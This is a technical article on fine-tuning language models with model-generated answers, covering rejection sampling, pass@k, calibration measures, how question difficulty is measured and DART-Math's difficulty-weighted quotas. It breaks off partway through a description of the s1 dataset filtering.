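# Difficulty-weighted fine-tuning and training on model-generated answers

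## Supervised fine-tuning on answers written by a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the further training of a pretrained language model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text of every kind, and SFT then teaches it to answer questions in the form, and ideally with the skill, of the training responses. People wrote those responses in the early years, but now a model often writes them. Developers sample answers to a set of questions, discard those that fail some check, and train on the rest. Many developers also make hard questions count for more than easy ones, a practice called difficulty weighting.

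### The loss and a single training step

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From a prompt and the beginning of a response, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the response and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\;-\;\dots\;-\;\log p_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\Big]$$

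The loss sums the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in each response, then averages these sums over the prompt-response pairs in the training set $\mathcal{D}$. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula for maths and programming problems, and *SWE-Critix* (2026) uses it to train a model to judge the work of coding agents. Prompt tokens are left out of the sum, so the model isn't trained to predict them. *WHALE* (2026), a recipe for training an agent together with the software around it, also leaves out the output of the agent's tools.

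A training step takes a small batch of pairs. At each position, the model receives the prompt and the response's earlier tokens as input, and the training program looks up the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the total loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the target token's raw score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. A token with probability 0.99 therefore changes almost nothing, while the push to raise an unlikely token's score is close to its maximum. Because the probabilities at a position sum to one, raising the target's probability lowers the combined probability of the other tokens by the same amount.

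The formula does not depend on whether an answer is correct, so a wrong answer in $\mathcal{D}$ affects the parameters just as a right one would. This is why much of the work on model-written data goes into deciding what $\mathcal{D}$ contains.

### Why a model writes the answers

The plainest reason to train on model-written answers is that models produce them faster than people do. Training responses for reasoning tasks usually include a chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before a final answer, which people are slow to write. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) judged it infeasible to collect such reasoning by hand for every interesting problem. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generated 35,000 solutions to maths problems in about one hour on a single A100 graphics processor, though that figure counts all the solutions generated, not just those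 kept.

Model-written answers are also easier to obtain in large numbers. A human-written dataset typically has one solution per problem, and a model can write a hundred. New questions are harder to produce. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, remark that a well-educated student can solve hundreds of word problems in a day but will struggle to invent varied ones. Generating new questions improved their results little or not at all, but generating more answers to existing questions helped. Tong and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, also describe the human solutions in their training sets as less detailed than synthetic ones and less useful to learn from.

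Model-written solutions keep some of their advantage over human ones when the number of each is equal. Singh and colleagues took the roughly 5,000 questions in the training part of MATH, a set of competition problems, for which Google's PaLM 2-L had produced at least one correct solution. They fine-tuned the model on one human solution per question and, separately, on one randomly chosen model-written solution per question. The model-written solutions gave the better result. They suspect this is because such text is closer to what the model would have produced anyway. The comparison somewhat favours the model-written solutions because it leaves out the roughly 2,500 questions that PaLM 2-L failed, for which only human solutions were available.

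Training data is self-generated if the model being trained wrote it, and teacher-generated if another model did. A teacher need not be larger than its student. Tong and colleagues used answers from one 7-billion-parameter model to train other models with up to 70 billion parameters. A teacher can, however, answer questions that the student cannot. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, PaLM 2-S did better after training on several solutions per question from the larger PaLM 2-L than after training on its own solutions, probably because PaLM 2-L had solved more of the questions.

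Self-generated data requires no other model, which matters most to whoever already has the strongest one. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) had Qwen3 models write answers and judge them without an answer key, then trained the models on the answers that passed. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 59.3% to 69.3%.

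### Sample, check, keep, fine-tune, repeat

The basic procedure is short:

1. Sample one or more answers to each question.
2. Run each answer past a verifier, which may be an answer key, a test run, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) or a model acting as judge.
3. Keep the answers that pass.
4. Fine-tune on them with the SFT loss.
5. Go back to the start with the fine-tuned model as the new sampler.

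Sampling many answers and keeping only those that pass is called rejection sampling.

Zelikman and colleagues described the loop for language models in March 2022, inspired by an older reinforcement-learning technique called Expert Iteration. They began with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples, and a large set of questions with known answers but no reasoning. They trained only on reasoning that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned the original model afresh in each round to avoid overfitting. Progress stopped when the model kept getting the remaining questions wrong, because those questions contributed no training text. To fix this, they showed the model the right answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the answer from the training prompt. The model then scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty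 times its size. Singh and colleagues later chose not to show the model the answer, because in early trials this produced many more solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning.

*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, August 2023) applied the loop to machine translation, where no answer key exists. A reward model scored each translation, and the researchers fine-tuned only on those above a threshold. They raised the threshold with each pass, so the training set became smaller and better. They also kept the original data in the mix, partly to guard against model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can result from repeated training on generated data.

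Yuan and colleagues ran the loop once, under the name rejection-sampling fine-tuning, on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K. They sampled 100 answers per question, discarded those with a wrong result or faulty arithmetic, and kept one answer for each distinct list of equations. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 35.9% after ordinary SFT to 41.7%, and to 49.3% when they pooled the answers of several models. Their largest model, LLaMA-33B, gained nothing. It got 88.7 of every 100 samples right, but those contained only 2.78 distinct solutions per question, compared with 5.25 for the 7B model, so training on them added little.

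Singh and colleagues returned to repeated rounds in December 2023. They capped the number of solutions at ten per problem, since rejection sampling otherwise fills the training set with answers to easy questions. They also wrote down what the fine-tuning step maximises:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\right]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, so this is the SFT objective restricted to accepted answers. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, describes its rejection-sampling stage the same way, as ordinary likelihood training on accepted answers instead of a teacher's.

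The formula closely resembles reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model samples answers and receives a reward when a checker accepts them. Both make accepted answers more probable. Reinforcement learning keeps sampling new answers as the model changes, while the classic loop samples a large batch from a frozen copy and trains on that. *WHALE* falls between the two. It trains on the accepted answers from one batch of prompts and copies the new weights to the sampler before sampling answers for the next batch.

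The loop is common practice in 2026. *GLM-5* (2026) reports rejection sampling for the model's logical-reasoning data, and Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT on records of coding agents' work that the developers had validated by execution. SFT usually comes early in a longer training sequence. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each specialist model goes through initial fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with GRPO, a common algorithm. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also put SFT before reinforcement learning.

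AI agents that train other models also use the loop. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), an agent running on GLM-5.2 improved a 4-billion-parameter model with three rounds of rejection sampling on GSM8K. On the much harder AIME 2025, a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved none of five problems before filtered training and none of thirty afterward.

### Pass rate, pass@k and temperature

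The pass rate of a question is the share of a model's sampled answers that are correct, and the fail rate is the share that are wrong. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, which equals $1-(1-p)^k$ for a question with true pass rate $p$. It can be much higher than the pass rate. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) shows three programming problems on which OpenAI's Codex had pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten samples solve the problem with a pass rate of 0.17 about 84% of the time, and a hundred samples solve the one with 0.005 about 39% of the time. Across the paper's full set of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

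Nobody knows the true $p$, and putting an estimate into that formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues instead draw $n \geq k$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and average the following over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With one correct answer out of ten and $k=5$, the estimate is 0.50, compared with 0.41 from the naive formula.

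In the loop, pass@k also measures coverage, the share of questions that get at least one training answer when $k$ answers are sampled per question. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* reports sampling eight answers for each of 6,000 prompts and getting an accepted answer for 1,940 of them, about 32%. The other prompts dropped out of the training set.

Coverage depends partly on how varied the samples are, and developers control that through the sampling temperature. The model gives each candidate token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the temperature $\tau$ divides the scores before they become probabilities:

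$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

When a model chooses between two tokens whose scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 73% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Low temperatures work better for a single attempt, and higher ones work better for many, because the attempts vary more and only one has to succeed. For one of their smaller models, Chen et al. found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Yuan et al. and Singh et al. both sampled their training answers at 0.7.

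### Measuring confidence

Fine-tuning can change both how confident a model is and how often it is right. Calibration is how well the two agree. *EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) computes confidence by asking the model whether its answer is correct and dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". It then reports three measures.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to the bins' sizes. With $N$ answers in total,

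$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for random ranking.

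Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right. All ten fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30. The Brier score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33. The AUROC is 0.5, because identical confidences cannot separate right from wrong. Changing only the confidences moves the three measures in different directions (the ECE here uses ten equal bins):

| Confidence in the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
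|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in all | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% in all | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 95% in the six right, 85% in the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.0 |

A model that always reports 60% has a perfect ECE but doesn't help its user decide which answers to trust. The model in the last row has the worst ECE of the three, even though it ranks its answers perfectly.

### Two choices

A developer who runs the loop has to choose which questions get the emphasis and which answers to let in. *GLM-5* records a decision of each kind: its developers kept only those maths and science problems that challenged the earlier GLM-4.7, and they used rejection sampling to select data for logical reasoning. Both choices fit into the loss as multipliers on each answer's log-probability:

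$$-\sum_{(x,y)} w(x)\,a(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The weight $w(x)$ sets how much question $x$ counts in training, either through extra copies or through the loss. The value of $a(x,y)$ is 1 if the verifier accepts answer $y$ and 0 otherwise. The open questions are when a larger $w$ on hard questions improves the model, and what else the model can learn from answers the verifier accepts.

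## How the difficulty of an example is measured

Before giving hard questions more weight, a developer needs to score how hard each question is. The score can come from the model's own attempts, the results of many other models, the text of a reference answer, or the opinion of a person or a model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that no universal measure exists in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*. Common measures often disagree, and a faulty question can score as hard on most of them.

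### Fail rate

Measuring a fail rate requires a question, a model, a verifier and $n$ sampled answers. Reusing the correct answers as training data offsets some of the computation used for sampling. Tong and colleagues did this, sampling answers to each question until it had 192 correct ones or reached a cap, so hard questions received more samples than easy ones.

Most developers take far fewer samples, so their measured pass rates are rough. If the true pass rate is $p$, the rate measured from $n$ samples is typically off by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a question the model gets right half the time, eight samples give an error of about 18 percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many samples.

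The error matters most when the measured pass rate is zero. If a question's true pass rate is $p$, all $n$ samples fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. With a true pass rate of 5%, eight samples all fail with probability $0.95^8$, or about 66%.

| True pass rate | No success in 8 samples | In 16 | In 32 | In 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 72% | 28% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 3% | under 0.1% |
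| 20% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Suppose a training set contains 100 questions that the model can never solve and 100 with a pass rate of 5%. If the model is sampled eight times on each question, it will fail every time on about 166 of them, 66 of which are solvable. A developer who discards all 166 as unsolvable loses about two-thirds of the solvable questions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that the model is almost certain to solve a 5% question at least once in 256 samples.

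A run of failures only puts an upper limit on the pass rate. At 95% confidence, the limit after $n$ failures is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is 31% for eight failures, 17% for 16 and 4.6% for 64. *REIN* (2026), a method that trains models to abstain when they are unreliable, uses 16 samples per question as a compromise, because the compute required grows in proportion to the number of samples.

Whether 16 samples are enough depends on the questions. In *Nice Fold or Hero Call* (2026), 19.31% of the questions with no success in the first eight samples had a success by the sixteenth. Only 0.43% gained their first success between the sixteenth and the twenty-fourth, and none did in the next eight. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) started from problems with no correct answer in 128 samples, and a fresh 128 samples solved about 19.5% of them. The two results are compatible if the second set contained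 many more problems with a pass rate near 1% or below, because a first success on such problems often takes many samples.

### Difficulty depends on the model and its token limit

A question's fail rate depends on which model attempts it. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), which describes a method for generating reinforcement-learning problems, reports results for 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano did not solve on every attempt. When gpt-oss-120b attempted the same problems, 32.3% of them moved between the groups "never solved", "sometimes solved" and "always solved". Some of that movement must be sampling noise, since gpt-oss-120b had only eight attempts per problem.

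The length limit on answers also affects measured difficulty. Raising gpt-oss-120b's limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens reduced the share of problems counted as hard from 33.1% to 10.6%, because many of them had only needed longer answers.

Weighting by a fail rate from another model, or from an earlier stage of training, can thus emphasize the wrong questions. But measuring the fail rate again for every model is expensive. Hoang, Zhang and Lu, in *Difficulty–Diversity Collaborative Filtering for Data-Efficient LLM Fine-Tuning*, instead test a model on a small seed set and predict which of the remaining questions it would answer correctly. They report a 100- to 200-fold cut in annotation cost, with results comparable to fine-tuning on the full dataset.

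### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where it estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students from the same set of results. Researchers now put language models in the students' place. The input is a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each question. The output is an ability $\theta_j$ for each model and a difficulty $\beta_i$ for each question. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

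$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two more units raise it to 88%. The fitting program estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain the table.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty this way using results from between 4,354 and 5,870 models per dataset. They took the results from a public leaderboard, so they did not have to run the models themselves. They checked the estimates against two Qwen3 models whose results were not used in the fit. Both were less accurate on the questions with higher estimated difficulty.

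When every model has answered every question, the Rasch model ranks questions by the share of models that failed them, because the answers to a question affect its estimated difficulty only through the number that are correct. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, fitted the Rasch model to 35 models' answers to 2,000 maths questions and reported two questions with the same accuracy, 37.14%, but difficulties of 0.599 and 0.778. They attribute the gap to stronger models that solved only the first question. The Rasch formula can't produce such a gap from those 35 models' answers, so the gap probably comes from another part of the procedure, such as the synthetic answers the researchers added to enlarge the table of answers.

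Unlike the Rasch model, richer versions of IRT take account of which models succeed. They add parameters for how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, for lucky guesses, and for a ceiling on how often the best model succeeds. Kordi and colleagues tried these versions and went back to the Rasch model. With a ceiling in the formula, questions that no model had answered were placed in the middle of the difficulty scale, because a ceiling near zero explained the failures as well as a high difficulty did.

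An IRT difficulty also depends on the models in the table. Li and colleagues compared their difficulties with the levels published with the dataset, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.34 with all 35 models and 0.28 with only the 11 from the Qwen family. Adding five models to the 35 barely changed the ranking. But the ranking describes the group of models, and the model being trained may have quite different weaknesses.

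### Loss on the reference answer

A developer with a reference answer can compute the model's average loss per token on it instead of sampling. This average is the SFT loss for that answer divided by its number of tokens. If the average is $\ell$, the perplexity is $e^{\ell}$. The calculation takes one pass through the model and needs no verifier. Liu and colleagues grouped solutions from OpenMath, a large dataset of maths problems, by their average loss per token under Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The groups' losses ranged from 0.4 to 2.2, or perplexities of about 1.5 to 9.

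Loss measures how unexpected the text is to the model, which can differ a lot from how difficult the question is for the model to solve. A correct solution in unusual notation has a high loss even if the model would easily find the answer in its own way. A solution the model could not have found can also have a low loss, because most of its tokens are routine once the earlier steps are given. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, one decisive token with a probability of 0.01 adds less than 0.005 to the average loss.

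Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which model-written answers had lower perplexity than human ones. Human solutions in a mixed dataset could therefore rank as harder because of their style alone. Style also affects training. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model's score fell well below its starting point. To reduce this drop, they replaced those solutions with correct ones sampled from Qwen and Llama models.

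### Length of the reference chain of thought

Counting the tokens in a reference solution takes even less computation, and Liu and colleagues used this count as their main measure. They grouped examples by length, from under 1,000 tokens to between 16,000 and 20,000. To justify the choice, they compared length with pass rates on OpenMath, which come from 32 samples per problem by Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a much larger model that could also use tools. Problems with longer solutions had lower pass rates. Length also correlated with difficulty in artificial arithmetic problems, where a program sets the number of operations.

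Elsewhere, the link between answer length and difficulty is much less reliable. Kordi and colleagues found that length had a correlation of 0.56 with IRT difficulty on MATH, but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, and −0.17 on GPQA-Extended, a set of graduate-level science questions. The last two are multiple-choice, and the length of a multiple-choice answer need not reflect the reasoning behind it. The number of reasoning steps was also an inconsistent measure. Its correlation with difficulty was 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH, although the MATH questions all came from the hardest official level, which leaves less variation in difficulty to detect.

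Li and colleagues add that a step count is misleading when a question has a shortcut, and that it doesn't reflect how demanding the arithmetic is. The length of a solution also depends on who wrote it. If two models wrote the reference solutions, the questions answered by the wordier model will look harder.

### Ratings by a model judge

A judge model can estimate difficulty from the text of the question alone, either by rating each question on a scale or by comparing two questions and picking the harder one. The Bradley–Terry model turns many such comparisons into one score per question. It uses the same curve as the Rasch model, with the difference between two questions' scores in place of the difference between ability and difficulty.

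Comparisons tend to work better than ratings. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) tested both on questions from two US medical licensing exams, where real candidates' answers had established the difficulty. Comparisons by open-weight models were the most consistent single predictor. The best combinations of signals reached correlations of 0.447 and 0.494 with the real difficulty, about the same as direct ratings by Claude Opus 5 (0.443 and 0.488). The best system in a 2024 competition on one of these exams had reached 0.25.

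This is useful for exam boards, but a correlation below 0.5 still puts many questions in the wrong order. It also measures difficulty for people rather than for models. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested more than 20 models and found that their ratings agreed with each other but didn't match how hard people found the questions. The models were also poor at predicting their own limitations, so asking a model how hard it finds a question is a weak substitute for having it try.

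### Human levels

Some datasets include difficulty labels assigned by people. MATH has five levels, and GPQA has ratings by experts. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) notes that such labels are costly to collect at scale and mainly reflect difficulty for humans. Levels described as "human" may not be assigned by people. Li and colleagues' comparison uses levels from a scale from human maths competitions, but they note that models can now assign such levels automatically.

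A question's difficulty for people often differs from its difficulty for models. In Kordi and colleagues' data, a third-grade question about pushing a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving was in the hardest tenth for models, while a college-level question about classifying an enzyme was in the easiest tenth. Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, found that on Japanese quiz questions, models had more trouble than people with numerical answers and with answers that have no Wikipedia entry.

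*Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) is the main evidence that IRT difficulties match human judgements, reporting good agreement with the majority view in surveys. According to Kordi and colleagues, however, its creators had searched for the subset of models whose rankings best matched human judgements, which would favour agreement. Kordi and colleagues used every model on the leaderboard and found mostly weak correlations.

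Human difficulty ratings have the advantage of staying the same as a model changes. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports results from linear probes, which are simple predictors fitted to a model's internal activations, on 60 models. The probes recovered human difficulty ratings well and model-derived ratings much less well. During training with GRPO, the human signal grew stronger and the model-derived one weaker. A developer who relies on model-derived difficulty therefore has reason to remeasure it during training.

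### Hard questions and faulty ones

If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the question correctly has a fail rate of 100%, and its loss on the reference answer is likely to be high. An ambiguous question can have the same effect. Any weighting that favours high fail rates will favour these questions too.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that many of the tasks a model never solved had faulty tests. They studied SWE-Gym, where a model reads a report of a software problem and writes a fix, and hidden tests decide whether the fix is correct. Qwen3.5-9B attempted each task eight times. Of the tasks it never solved, 74% had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it solved sometimes. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged the tests without seeing any pass rates, and a test counted as faulty only if it rejected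 an actual alternative fix that followed the report. Using labels by human annotators from a separate study, the figures were 61% and 21%.

The repairs are even stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the reports of some faulty tasks, and the model then solved these tasks an average of 2.1 more times out of eight. When they measured unchanged tasks again, the average did not change. One task went from zero successes to seven after they added a single sentence. An audit on this scale is laborious, but a model can catch most of the faults by reading the tests. Claude's ratings, made without running any code, matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT's did on 95%.

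For questions with a fixed answer key, IRT offers another way to tell hard questions from faulty ones. Strong models should do better than weak ones on a hard question, but they may do worse on a question with a wrong key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted two curves to each question using results from 114 models. In one, the chance of matching the key rises towards 1 with ability, and in the other it falls towards 0. They ranked questions by how much better the falling curve fitted. Of the top 200, 95% had a wrong key, judging by reference labels that GPT-5.4 compiled from several strong models' opinions. Many of the errors came from a benchmark's construction rules or from older datasets it had copied. Other flagged questions had no single best answer.

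Land and Bikel set aside the questions on which every generative model gave the same answer, because the comparison requires models that disagree. If that shared answer differs from the answer key, they treat the agreement as a sign that the key may be wrong.

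## Giving hard questions a larger share of the training set

Rejection sampling already gives easier questions more weight. Suppose a developer samples 40 answers to each of three questions, with pass rates of 90%, 30% and 2%, and keeps every correct answer. The questions yield about 36, 12 and 1 correct answers. The easiest supplies nearly three-quarters of the training examples, and the hardest has a 45% chance of supplying none. Keeping every correct answer makes $w(x)$ in the weighted loss proportional to the pass rate.

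A limit on the number of answers per question only removes excess answers to easy questions. With the limit of ten that Singh and colleagues used, the three questions would supply 10, 10 and 1 answers.

The same bias appears in MetaMathQA, a well-regarded maths dataset that GPT-3.5 generated. Tong and colleagues examined the part that gives new answers to the MATH training questions. Level 5, the hardest of the five levels, has the most original questions, but 51.1% of its questions had no new answer, and it supplied only 10.5% of the samples. Overall coverage can hide this bias. When Tong and colleagues ran ordinary rejection sampling themselves, 84.9% of the MATH training questions got at least one correct answer, but coverage was 99.6% on level 1 and 62.9% on level 5. The bias is milder on GSM8K, where models solve most of the questions.

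### DART-Math: more samples for harder questions

More sampling can fill most of these gaps. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, the 7-billion-parameter model that Tong and colleagues used as their sampler, solved 90% of a set of 500 MATH questions at least once when it had over 100 attempts at each. Their method, Difficulty-Aware Rejection Tuning (DART), gives each question a quota of correct answers and keeps sampling until it is full:

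1. Sample answers to the question, check each against the answer key and compute the fail rate.
2. Set the quota. Under the Uniform rule, every question gets the same quota $k_u$. Under the Prop2Diff rule ("proportional to difficulty"), the quota is the fail rate times a constant $k_p$.
3. Stop when the quota is full or the number of samples reaches a cap $n_{\max}$. A question that reaches the cap keeps whatever correct answers it has.
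4. Under Prop2Diff, keep at least one correct answer to every question, even if its quota rounds to zero.

Tong and colleagues set $k_u$ to 40 and $k_p$ to 192. The expected number of samples is the quota divided by the pass rate, which gives the following for the three questions:

| Pass rate | Correct answers from 40 samples | Uniform: quota | Samples needed | Prop2Diff: quota | Samples needed |
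|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36 | 40 | 44 | 19 | 21 |
| 30% | 12 | 40 | 133 | 134 | 447 |
| 2% | 1 | 40 | 2,000 | 188 | 9,400 |

For the three questions, ordinary rejection sampling uses 120 samples, Uniform uses about 2,200 and Prop2Diff uses about 9,900. Nearly all the extra computation goes to the hardest question. With a cap of 2,048 samples, that question would get about 41 correct answers, just enough for Uniform but less than a quarter of its Prop2Diff quota.

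The two rules produced datasets of about 590,000 examples each, from the same GSM8K and MATH training questions. They distribute the answers very differently:

| Average answers per question | GSM8K | MATH level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 39.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 39.5 | 37.1 |
| Prop2Diff | 8.5 | 14.3 | 33.5 | 54.9 | 79.6 | 107.1 |

Some earlier methods also made extra attempts at questions a model had failed, but they kept only a few answers to each. When Tong and colleagues imitated one of these methods, ToRA, they got an average of 5.0 answers per GSM8K question and 3.8 per level 5 question. The extra attempts had improved coverage, but the training set still favoured easy questions.

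### What the extra answers bought

Tong and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on each dataset and, for comparison, on an equally large dataset built by ordinary rejection sampling with the same sampler. They tested the models on GSM8K, MATH and four other maths benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Base model | Average of six: ordinary | Uniform | Prop2Diff | MATH: ordinary | Prop2Diff | GSM8K: ordinary | Prop2Diff |
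|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 | 38.7 | 45.5 | 82.3 | 81.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 46.6 | 81.7 | 81.1 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 53.6 | 88.2 | 86.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 90.3 | 89.6 |

On the two weaker models, Prop2Diff raised the average by 4.5 points, but Uniform had already produced most of that gain. Removing the bias towards easy questions therefore helped more than adding a bias towards hard ones. Adding the bias towards hard questions also lowered GSM8K scores by 0.8 to 1.5 points, which put all four models slightly below ordinary rejection sampling on that test. Each loss is not much larger than the sampling error on a test of 1,319 questions, but all four scores fell.

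The average gain was only about one point on DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama3-70B. Tong and colleagues suspect that these models had already learned most of what they could from the training questions, because their pretraining included so much mathematics. Their scaling experiment on MATH supports this for DeepSeekMath-7B. The model passed 50% after a few thousand training examples, and increasing the number to nearly a million added about three points, compared with more than 20 for Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. With so little left to gain from these questions, the distribution of answers among them can't matter much. Tong and colleagues expect new questions to help such models more.

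The sampler, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, may also have limited the scores. It averages 49.3% on the six benchmarks, almost exactly the same as both strong models after fine-tuning. This can't be the whole explanation, since Llama3-70B beat the sampler on MATH by three points.

Another experiment tested whether one correct answer per question is enough. For small training sets, guaranteeing one answer to each easy question under Prop2Diff raised GSM8K accuracy by about 8 points. Guaranteeing one answer to each hard question under ordinary rejection sampling had little effect on MATH accuracy. Hard questions seem to need many worked answers, so a developer who measures only coverage may think the bias is gone when most of its effect remains.

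Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million samples to fill the quotas of more than 95% of the questions, which took about 160 days of computing on a single A100 processor. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting dataset for three epochs takes about three days on one A100. They estimate that filling 90% of the quotas would have taken about 5 million samples under Uniform and somewhat over 15 million under Prop2Diff, and they think this might have worked about as well. They also point out that other developers can reuse a public dataset without repeating the sampling.

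Later methods adjust the schedule or the target. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives problems 2 attempts, then 10, then 100, narrowing to harder problems each time. A question with a 2% pass rate that gets all 112 attempts has about a 90% chance of at least one correct answer. This takes far fewer attempts than filling a quota of 40 correct answers, but it yields only about two on average.

How much to favour hard questions is less settled. In *DAST*, Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own answers and gave challenging questions extra samples. With the same amount of data, a balanced mix of difficulty levels worked better than one with more hard examples. They suggest that too many hard examples shift the training data so far that the model gets worse at simple questions. In DART-Math, favouring hard questions still worked slightly better than equal quotas, but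 another model had written the answers.

### Removing the easy questions

Deleting easy questions takes much less compute than sampling more answers to hard ones, but it doesn't fully correct the bias. Without the 90% question, the 12 answers to the 30% question make up over nine-tenths of the remaining answers. Deletion works better when the training set has one answer per question, because the remaining questions then count equally.

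For its Llama 4 models in April 2025, Meta used Llama models as judges to tag easy examples, and removed more than half of its fine-tuning data this way (*The Llama 4 herd*, 2025). It then ran a light round of SFT on the harder remainder. For Behemoth, the largest model, Meta removed 95% of the SFT data. It says it made this larger cut because it needed to focus on quality and efficiency, but does not say that difficulty was the criterion.

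Meta's reason for the smaller cut differs from that of Tong and colleagues. Meta had found that SFT can constrain a model too much, reducing exploration during later reinforcement learning and lowering accuracy in reasoning, coding and maths. On this view, easy examples do harm by fixing the model's behaviour too early. The explanation is plausible, but the announcement includes no comparison with a model trained on the full data. Meta also switched to harder prompts for reinforcement learning, so the models' final scores don't show the effect of the SFT cut alone.

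Two academic projects from early 2025 went further and kept about a thousand questions. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions, mostly in maths and science, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write the reasoning and answers. They then cut the set in stages:

1. Removing failed requests and badly formatted examples left 51,581 questions.
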